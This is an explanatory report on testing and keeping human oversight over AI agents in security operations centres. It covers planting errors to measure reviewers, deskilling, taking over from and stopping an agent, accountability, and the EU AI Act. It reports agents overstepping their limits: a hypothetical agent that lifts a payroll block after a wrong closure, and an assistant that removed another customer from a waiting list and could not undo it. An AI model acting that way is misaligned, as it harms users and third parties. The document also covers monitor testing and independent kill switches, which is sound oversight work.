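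*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that catching an error can depend heavily on where the reviewer looks. In its experiment, an AI model checked short financial briefs, some containing one planted wrong figure, by looking up lines in company accounts. It caught about a third of the wrong figures when it could look up one line and all of them when it could look up nine. It recognised the error whenever it checked the right line. People may be less dependable, since they can look at the right line and explain the error away.

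Analysts who know that their manager counts opened records may open them without reading. A planted error can still show whether they read the records if the only evidence of it is in one record, such as the mail log that places Dana's phone in Leeds. An analyst who rejects the agent's closure and cites the phone's location must have read that log.

### Planting the errors

Tests like this are common in some other fields. American clinical laboratories, for example, must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose similar tests for the people who review AI agents' work inside AI companies. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors, but they report that nobody has published a comparable test of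 the human reviewers behind such monitors.

A SOC could run a test as follows:

1. Collect realistic cases from past incidents and from exercises in which colleagues attack the company's systems. The best cases are attacks that the agent really did clear. If there are too few, adapt attacks that it caught, as Bono did, and check that no detail in the new explanation obviously conflicts with the evidence.
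2. Vary the mistakes. The planted figures in *Counting the Bandages* included an out-of-date number and one from another company. A security agent might similarly cite yesterday's login, or the login of another employee with the same surname.
3. Plant both false negatives and false positives, and mix in correct outputs prepared in the same way. If every planted case is a wrong clearance, analysts can do well just by rejecting clearances.
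4. Assign some analysts at random to judge the same cases without seeing the agent's verdict.
5. Tell analysts the result soon after each decision, and retire cases that many of them have seen.

The comparison group in the fourth step is easy to leave out, but the results can be very misleading without it. In the Microsoft trial, analysts accepted about half of the wrong "malicious" verdicts, but the control group made the same mistake almost as often. Without that group, the result would have looked like serious over-reliance.

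The test must not interfere with real work. Planted attacks should be copies of closed incidents, so that no live attacker benefits if an analyst misses one. The copies need to be separate from the agent's real tools, or approving a planted request to isolate a machine could disconnect a laptop someone is using. One person outside the shift should hold the list of planted cases and stop any escalation of these cases from reaching the on-call team. That person should be able to pause the test during a real incident and remove the planted cases from the SOC's statistics when the test ends.

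Pistillo and colleagues propose planting errors throughout the agents' activity, not only among the cases that reach a reviewer. This matters because reviewers can perform well on the cases they see while most of the danger never reaches them. Suppose a SOC plants 60 attacks, the agent passes 45 to analysts and the analysts catch 40. The analysts catch 89% of the attacks they see, but a third of the 60 get through, 15 of them because the agent never passed them on.

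### How many errors to plant

If analysts catch 33 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 55%, but another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different figure. A rough 95% interval for the true rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of planted errors. For 33 out of 60, the interval is about 42% to 68%. For 11 out of 20, which is also 55%, it is about 33% to 77%. The smaller test can't distinguish reviewers who miss two thirds of the errors from reviewers who miss fewer than a quarter.

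A confidence interval of 10 percentage points either side of the catch rate requires about 100 planted errors, and one of 5 points requires nearly 400. Changes in the catch rate are harder to measure. If a SOC plants 60 errors in spring and 60 in autumn, the rate has to move by about 18 points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If analysts catch 20 out of 20 errors, it gives an interval with no width, as if the result were certain. An exact calculation puts the lower limit at about 83%.

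Sixty different cases, each judged by only one analyst, make a better test than six cases judged by ten analysts each, though both produce 60 answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people's scores on practical tasks depended heavily on which tasks they happened to get. A test with six phishing emails may show how well analysts handle those six emails and not much else.

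The wrongful override rate is easier to measure because correct outputs are plentiful. If analysts override 12 of 240 correct outputs, the rate is 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 8%. The SOC still needs to confirm that those 240 outputs were correct, which is another reason to prepare them in advance.

### Errors that both the agent and the reviewer miss

Planted errors may be easier to catch than the agent's own. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio measures the difference. Earlier it described one AI model checking another, but it applies equally to a person checking an agent. It compares the errors that get past both with the number that would get past both if they failed independently:

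ρ = share of decisions that are wrong and get through ÷ (agent's error rate × reviewer's miss rate on planted errors)

The ratio can easily exceed 1 even if the reviewer never sees the agent's verdict, because some cases are hard for everyone. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent's errors | 50 (1%) | 450 (9%) | 500 (5%) |
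| Reviewer's miss rate | 10% | 50% | 30% on planted errors spread evenly |
| Errors that get through | 5 | 225 | 230 |

If the agent's errors and the reviewer's misses were independent, a miss rate of 30% would let through 150 of 500 errors. The actual number is 230, so ρ, the ratio of actual to expected misses, is about 1.5. The number is higher because most of the agent's errors are in the cases where the reviewer is weakest, even though the agent and the reviewer haven't influenced each other.

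Ghanem predicts that the ratio will be higher when reviewers see the agent's verdict before making their own judgement. That seems likely, but the evidence is indirect. A SOC could test it by measuring the ratio with the verdict shown and with it hidden.

This test would need a lot of data because it depends on first finding the agent's real errors. If the agent is wrong in 1% of decisions, finding 60 errors means independently investigating about 6,000 decisions. Wrongly cleared attacks are usually much rarer than that. Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each type of error and repeating the work whenever a model changes, which multiplies the number of decisions to investigate. Most SOCs will probably manage only a rough estimate for their most common type of alert.

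In the Microsoft trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17%. The ratio of about 2.7 looks similar to the previous figure, but the trial had so few analysts that the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 5.2.

The 2.7 compares two groups of people judging the same kind of planted error, one with the verdict and one without, so it measures the effect of seeing a wrong verdict. Ghanem's ratio compares the same reviewer on two kinds of error, the agent's own and planted ones. The trial could not have measured Ghanem's ratio, because the agent made no errors of its own on those emails. Reviewers could have a high value on one ratio and a value near 1 on the other. For example, analysts who never see the verdict can't be swayed by it, but may still miss the same difficult attacks that the agent misses.

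### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have much more experience with planted errors than SOCs do. Many use threat image projection, in which software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When screeners see a weapon, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, they check the bag again without the added image, in case it also contains a real weapon.

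*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest study of these scores. It covered 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system added an image to 2.9% of bags. The scores do measure something useful about how well people find weapons, since screeners with better scores were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers carried through the checkpoint in nearly 1,200 covert tests.

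Scoring individual screeners reliably took many images. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. This held only if the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if the result has consequences for the person. By the standard formula they use, 0.8 would take about 170 images and 0.9 about 390.

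Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) also recommended combining data to get a large enough sample and using a large, representative library of threats. Screeners at Buser's airport saw an average of about 1,650 test images each over the four years. An analyst who gets ten planted errors a month would need ten months to reach 100. A SOC can therefore assess its team as a whole much sooner than it can rank individual analysts.

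By contrast, GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, found that some American airports had failed to submit complete results in every year it examined, partly because of incompatible software. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport screening, later analysed several months of results. It judged the test images "an effective vigilance tool" but not much help in designing training, because the system adds the images at random.

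None of these studies compared checkpoints that used the test images with checkpoints that didn't, so they don't show how many more real weapons screeners catch because of the images. There is better evidence that the scores help identify people who need training.

### Why planted errors flatter reviewers

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted alerts. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images. The screeners found 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the added item looked wrong or because no terrorist would hide it where it was shown, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags. Analysts could recognise planted alerts from similar mistakes, such as an old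 date or the name of an employee who left last year. The SOC can ask analysts afterwards which cases they thought were tests, and check whether they guess better than chance.

Reviewers also become familiar with the cases by discussing them with each other. Peh and colleagues warn that a test item no longer measures the same thing once candidates have shared it. An attacker who learned the cases could also exploit them, so Ghanem advises keeping them secret and changing them regularly.

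Another problem is that planting errors makes them more common. Say an agent wrongly clears one attack in every 5,000 closures, and the SOC plants another 50 among them. Wrong closures are then about 50 times as frequent, and people catch a larger share of signals when signals are more common. If the SOC stops the test after a month, reviewers will probably become less attentive again and catch a smaller share of errors than the test measured.

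If the SOC keeps planting test cases, the extra attention is a benefit, because analysts can't tell which cases are real. Airports use test images partly for this reason. The measured rate describes how the SOC performs with planting, and managers shouldn't assume it would hold if the planting stopped.

Finally, real attackers are trying to get through. Screeners caught 88% of test images at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. But *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reports that undercover American investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests in 2015. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who said a failure rate of 80% in later tests was "in the ballpark".

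The comparison is not entirely fair, because the undercover tests took place in another country and covered the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and searches, while the test images measure only how well people read X-rays. But the gap is so large that it would be unwise to treat a score on planted cases as the chance of stopping a determined attacker.

Grover (2016), in *Aviation Security*, told the US Senate that an independent contractor's tests indicated that TSA's own covert tests had overstated its screeners' performance. A SOC that writes its own test cases could also make them too easy and overstate its reviewers' performance, so it should occasionally have outsiders prepare them.

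A catch rate measured with planted errors therefore probably overstates the share of real errors that reviewers catch. It is more reliable for comparing two forms of review, as long as the planted errors are equally realistic in both.

### Acting on the results

The SOC should decide what catch rate it needs before it runs the test. Suppose the agent wrongly clears about ten attacks a year that later reach an analyst, and the company can accept four of them getting through. Analysts then need to catch at least 60%. Because tests with planted errors tend to overstate how well reviewers catch real ones, the lower end of the interval around the measured rate should be above 60%, not just the rate itself.

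By this standard, 50 catches out of 60 would pass, with an interval of about 74% to 93%. Catching 42 out of 60 is encouraging, but the interval starts at 58%, so the SOC should plant more errors before relying on the review. If reviewers catch only 33 out of 60, the SOC has no good reason to count the review as an adequate safeguard.

The best response depends on the other measures.

| Result | Likely problem | Response |
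|---|---|---|
| Few errors caught, and evidence rarely opened | Complacency, or too many cases | Give analysts a smaller sample to investigate properly |
| Few errors caught, evidence opened, and the comparison group does much better | Automation bias | Hide the verdict until the analyst has recorded a judgement |
| Few errors caught, and the comparison group does no better | Analysts can't recognise these errors | Withdraw the action from the agent until training or an independent check works |
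| Most errors caught, but many correct outputs overridden | Too much suspicion, or unclear evidence | Make the evidence easier to check |
| Planted errors caught, but many of the agent's own get through | Shared weaknesses, or unrealistic tests | Plant harder cases and add a check that works differently |

If a risky action was acceptable only because people were reviewing it, and testing shows that they miss the errors, the agent should have less autonomy. For example, if analysts miss most of the agent's wrong closures of alerts on payroll laptops, the SOC should stop letting the agent close those alerts and have people investigate them from the beginning. Requiring analysts to approve each closure would give more work to the same people who missed the errors. For low-risk actions that people can easily undo, a poor catch rate may be a reason to drop the review and spend the time elsewhere.

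Managers should be very cautious about judging individual analysts by their test scores. Grover explains that American screeners who fail an operational test must leave that duty until they complete retraining. If a SOC set a pass mark of 12 out of 20, an analyst who catches 70% of errors would fail about one time in nine. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and the system that Buser and colleagues studied scored only hits and misses on test images. Screeners could improve such a score by reporting threats more often. Similarly, a SOC that rewards analysts for their catch rate alone would give them an incentive to reject correct outputs.

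## Preparing people to take over, stop the agent and answer for it

When an agent goes wrong, people have to stop it, repair the damage and do its work until it is safe to use again. They may be out of practice, although the evidence that AI erodes skill is mixed and none of it comes from security. A SOC can prepare by having analysts regularly investigate alerts without the agent and by rehearsing each step of a takeover. One person with the power to restrict or stop the agent should answer for what it does. European law requires some of this for high-risk AI, but most defensive agents are probably not high-risk under that law.

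### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the operators of an automated industrial plant are left with the tasks engineers couldn't work out how to automate, and have to take over when the automation fails. By then something is already wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual, but they have had less practice than people who run a plant by hand every day.

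In Bainbridge's account, operators lose their skill at the controls, so a formerly experienced operator may overshoot like a beginner and be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. They also forget how the plant behaves, because people recall best what they use often. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up a picture of what the plant was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency starts without one.

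Touch matters little in a SOC, but analysts can suffer the other losses. An analyst who comes in at 3am may know how to trace a stolen password but not know which of the agent's 40 open cases is urgent.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise on the job. She also reported a concern that the people monitoring automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, which their successors would never acquire. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) similarly argues that if AI takes over triage and log analysis, newcomers to security will lose the work that would have made them experts.

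### Measured losses of skill

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used AI on some dates and not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

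Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. This is a fall of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The two groups of patients differed, only 19 doctors took part, nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

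The last objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, the same proportion as the main result. The detection rate for advanced adenomas did not fall, but doctors found so few that the study could easily have missed a drop of a fifth. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for both.

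The missing inspection times are a bigger problem, because doctors who hurry find less. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or other changes over time could explain the result. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

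| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. The interval for the experienced doctors rules out a fall as large as the Polish one, at least on this measure.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps. The inexperienced doctors were learning throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. If the effect does fade, analysts in a SOC that has to work without its agent for a month may recover during that time, but they could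 still perform worse on the first night.

Research on pilots supports the worry that people lose skills when automation does the work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience. Pilots who rely on automation keep their ability to control the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Other research found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones, which matters for cyber defence because investigating an alert is almost entirely cognitive.

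### No measurements in security

No published study appears to have tested how well security analysts work without their agent after months of using it. Banstola and colleagues could have tested this during their fieldwork, but they measured how much of the agent's output analysts reused, not how well those analysts worked alone. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* bases its warning about deskilled security staff on studies from medicine and other fields.

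The consultancy Gartner predicts that 75% of SOC teams will experience erosion in foundational analysis skills by 2030, according to Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?*. Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028* reports another Gartner prediction in its title. Gartner's *AI's Double-Edged Sword* predicts that half of all enterprises will face irreversible skill shortages in at least two critical roles by 2030. None of these forecasts is evidence that analysts have already lost any skill. The first would also be hard to prove wrong, because "erosion" could mean almost any amount of loss.

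A SOC can collect its own evidence with little effort. Before deploying the agent, it can have analysts investigate a set of past cases by hand, then repeat the exercise every six months with new cases of similar difficulty. If half of the team starts using the agent a few months later than the rest, the SOC also gets the comparison group that the Polish study lacked.

### How much skill to keep

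Gan and Gan built an economic model in which an organisation pays for staff to practise checking work, and an automated checker also looks for errors but sometimes fails. A better automated checker makes each extra hour of staff practice less valuable while the checker works, so the organisation buys less practice.

In the model's illustration, an organisation with a fairly weak checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. An organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for routine practice. These percentages come from the model's assumptions, not from any real team. The organisation foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because practice costs more than the expected damage. A company that can't tolerate detecting only 21.5% of errors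 when the checker fails has to set a minimum level of skill and pay to maintain it.

Retraining after a failure comes too late to help with that failure. If staff lose a share d of their skill each month, and new training takes L months to have an effect, the skill they need at the start is

K = R ÷ (1 − d)^(L − 1)

where R is the least they can manage with. With a loss of 10% a month and training that works from the fourth month, K is 1.37 × R, so the team has to start 37% above its minimum. Nobody knows the true rate of loss for security analysts, which is another reason to test them regularly.

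In some industries, the law requires a minimum amount of practice. As Gan and Gan describe, a licensed American reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings within the last 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. These rules measure practice, which is easier to check than skill, but reactor operators also take an operating test every year.

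Encouraging practice may not be enough. The American aviation regulator began urging airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

A SOC could require each analyst to spend, say, half a day every two weeks investigating alerts from the original records. Analysts who review a random sample of the alerts the agent has closed, without seeing its verdict, already get this practice, so it need not be extra work. Nearly all of those alerts are harmless, so analysts also need past attacks to practise on. New recruits probably need several months of triage by hand before they review an agent's work, because they have no existing skill to maintain.

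Exercises can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends training people in general strategies for diagnosing problems. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that employers should rotate overseers and teach them to recognise their own fatigue. Their position paper doesn't test whether these measures work.

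### Taking over from the agent

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a SOC taking over from a faulty defensive agent, so Dana's stolen laptop serves as the example here. On Thursday at 07:30 she finds the laptop missing from her suitcase and phones the SOC. The agent had closed the alert about her login at 22:12 the night before. Suppose it then recorded Lisbon as a trusted location for her, closed four more alerts because of that record and lifted a block on her access to the payroll.

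| Step | Records | Permissions | Drill | Sign of an unprepared team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Overturned closures, daily totals of the agent's actions, users' reports | Any analyst may declare the agent suspect without proof | Hide one source of evidence from a test copy of the agent and time how long people take to notice | Outsiders discovered the last few failures |
| Reconstruct what happened | Every record the agent read and every change it made, in a log it can't edit | Analysts can read the log without the vendor's help | Give an analyst one wrong closure and an hour to list everything that followed from it | The agent's own summary is the only account |
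| Limit its access | The agent's accounts, keys and scheduled jobs | Whoever is on shift can make the agent read-only or cut it off | Cut off a test copy at night and time it | Only one person knows how |
| Undo its changes | The previous value of every setting it changed | Staff can reverse actions that the agent can't | Restore a copy of a changed system and check that it works | Nobody has ever restored a backup |
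| Work without it | Open cases in order of urgency | Analysts have their own access to logs and tools | Run half a shift with the agent's verdicts hidden | Analysts can't query the logs themselves |

Dana's call reveals this failure, but a SOC shouldn't depend on luck to notice one. Bainbridge points out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, and argues that automatic systems should fail obviously. A security agent that can't reach the mail logs should therefore report the gap and leave the alert open.

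To reconstruct what happened, the analyst starts from the wrong closure and works forwards through everything that relied on it, in this case the trusted location, the four alerts and the payroll access. The analyst then looks for the same mistake elsewhere, beginning with other employees who had trips in their calendars. As with suspected cheating, the evidence should come from the systems the agent touched and not from the agent's own description of what it did.

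The SOC often has to limit the agent's access before anyone fully understands what happened. It can withdraw one permission, such as the right to close alerts about foreign logins, make the agent read-only, or cut it off completely. The first two options let the agent keep helping with other work and suit an ordinary mistake. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, cutting it off is safer, because even read-only access can leak information.

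Each of the agent's tools should have its own account. If the agent shares an account with the backup software, stopping the agent will also stop the backups. The team also has to check for sessions that stay open after a password change and for jobs the agent has already scheduled.

The SOC first locks Dana's account to keep the thief out. It then undoes the earlier changes by reopening the alerts, removing Lisbon as a trusted location and restoring the payroll block. None of this recovers any salary data the thief has copied.

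The team needs to reverse only the bad decisions the agent made that night. If the agent quarantined 500 emails and 480 of them were phishing, releasing all 500 would deliver 480 attacks. The team can tell the bad decisions from the good ones only if the log records why the agent made each one.

Sometimes the agent can't reverse its own action. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-security agency, described a case in which an AI assistant in a gym-booking system removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user a place, and was unable to undo this (ASD, 2026). A defensive agent could similarly have permission to delete something but not to restore it.

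**Working without the agent.** *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on failed AI systems, points out that switching the agent off doesn't bring back the people or the knowledge it replaced. Suppose a SOC receives 100 alerts a day and each takes 20 minutes to investigate by hand, or about 33 hours of work in total. Four analysts with six productive hours each can investigate 72 alerts a day, so after five days 140 are waiting. The SOC should decide beforehand which kinds of alert can wait, which ones old playbooks can handle and whom it can call in.

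Analysts who are out of practice can make up for some of the lost skill by being more suspicious. In Gan and Gan's illustration, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% raises detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no improvement in skill. But at 100 alerts a day, that gives a team that is already behind about 15 more false alarms a day, so it makes sense only for the most valuable systems.

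Practice sessions need not leave the company exposed, because the agent can keep running in the background with its verdicts hidden. The SOC can compare those verdicts with the analysts' afterwards. Banstola and colleagues spoke to one analyst who said they no longer worked without the agent, and someone like that would be a good choice for the first session.

### Stopping it from outside

Ghanem argues that even if the agent acts without human approval, people still have to decide what it is for, answer for what it does and be able to stop it. For example, a person has to decide whether a late payroll is worse than a slightly higher chance of theft.

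Staff need a way to stop the agent that does not depend on the agent itself. An attacker who has corrupted the model may also have corrupted every check that runs on it, so typing "stop" into the agent's chat window is not enough. Staff should be able to disable its accounts in the company's login system or cut its network connection. A simple program with fixed rules could also stop the agent, for instance if it closes more than 500 alerts in ten minutes. A person still has to choose that limit and decide whether to trust the program.

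Ghanem recommends using exercises to measure how long it takes to stop the agent. Multiplying that time by the agent's maximum permitted rate of action gives the amount of damage the company must be able to repair. If the agent can delete 20 emails a minute and the team needs 15 minutes to stop it, the company must be able to restore 300 emails.

Stopping the agent can also be dangerous, because attackers want to switch off a company's defences, and an agent that stops halfway through a patch may leave a server broken. One reasonable arrangement is to let any analyst on shift stop the agent, but to alert several other people whenever this happens and require a more senior person's approval to restart it.

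In Ghanem's scheme, that senior person is an accountable owner who sets the agent's limits (its action envelope) and accepts the remaining risk. The owner should be independent of the team that builds or runs the agent, which in many companies would rule out the head of the SOC. But a small company may have nobody else who understands the agent well enough, and an informed owner with a conflict of interest is probably better than an independent one who does not understand the agent.

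### Blame without control

An agent's named owner may have no control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

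Say an analyst has to approve 400 closures in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the analyst can properly check 96 at most. When one of the other 304 turns out to be an attack, the log will list the analyst as the approver, although the person who decided on 400 closures a shift had far more influence over the result.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that people often can't do the checking that policies on human oversight of these algorithms expect, and that having a person in the process can make a flawed system look acceptable. Green proposes that institutions justify using an algorithm, show that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review. Companies aren't subject to democratic review, but they can still refuse to count human review as a safeguard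 until tests with deliberately planted errors show that reviewers catch mistakes.

Ghanem partly agrees, writing that an operator without the necessary competence, information and time "is not oversight and should not be counted as such", but still wants a named person to answer for the agent. This is partly because people decide more carefully when they expect to have to justify their decisions. It works only if the person can change the decisions they answer for. An owner who just signs a form once a year can't do that, and would only take the blame in place of someone more junior.

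A company can check whether an owner's authority is real by asking whether the owner has ever refused or reduced a permission, sees test results before the agent gets more autonomy, and can stop the agent without asking the people whose targets depend on it. If all the answers are no, the company can blame the owner when something goes wrong, but nobody is in charge of the agent.

In Dana's case, blaming the analyst on duty would be absurd, because the analyst never saw the alert. The main responsibility lies with whoever allowed the agent to close alerts about payroll laptops based on a chat reply that a thief could have typed. The vendor may share responsibility if the agent didn't work as described.

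### The EU AI Act and official guidance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names
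- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

People who are aware of automation bias can still be subject to it, so a system could meet the AI Act's awareness requirement while its overseers still accept most of its errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act puts most of the duty on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also describes the awareness requirement as hard to enforce. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the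 routine work.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Even then, most defensive agents will probably be exempt. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure. But under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The Commission's draft guidelines also exclude them, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but don't create rules of their own, and the draft guidelines can change.

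The exemption depends on the word "solely". If an agent at a power company blocks intruders and also shuts down overheating equipment, it has a purpose besides cybersecurity. The amended definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. The Act's high-risk list also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, so security software that scores employees as possible insider threats might qualify.

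Whatever the level of risk, organisations that use AI must take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with it. This duty was stronger before the 2026 amendment, when they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Teaching staff about the agent's known errors would be a natural way for a SOC to meet it.

Official guidance written for defensive agents is scarce. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) list insufficient governance as a main obstacle to using agents responsibly. They work at the US Army Cyber Institute and based their conclusions on expert discussions rather than measurements.

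ASD's advice after the gym incident is mainly for individuals. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, not giving them broad access, and having a person review, approve and monitor what the agents do. For organisations, ASD says that AI can support analysis, prioritisation and defensive decision-making. The advice on access is the most useful for a SOC, because limited permissions still protect the company when approvers have stopped reading the agent's requests.
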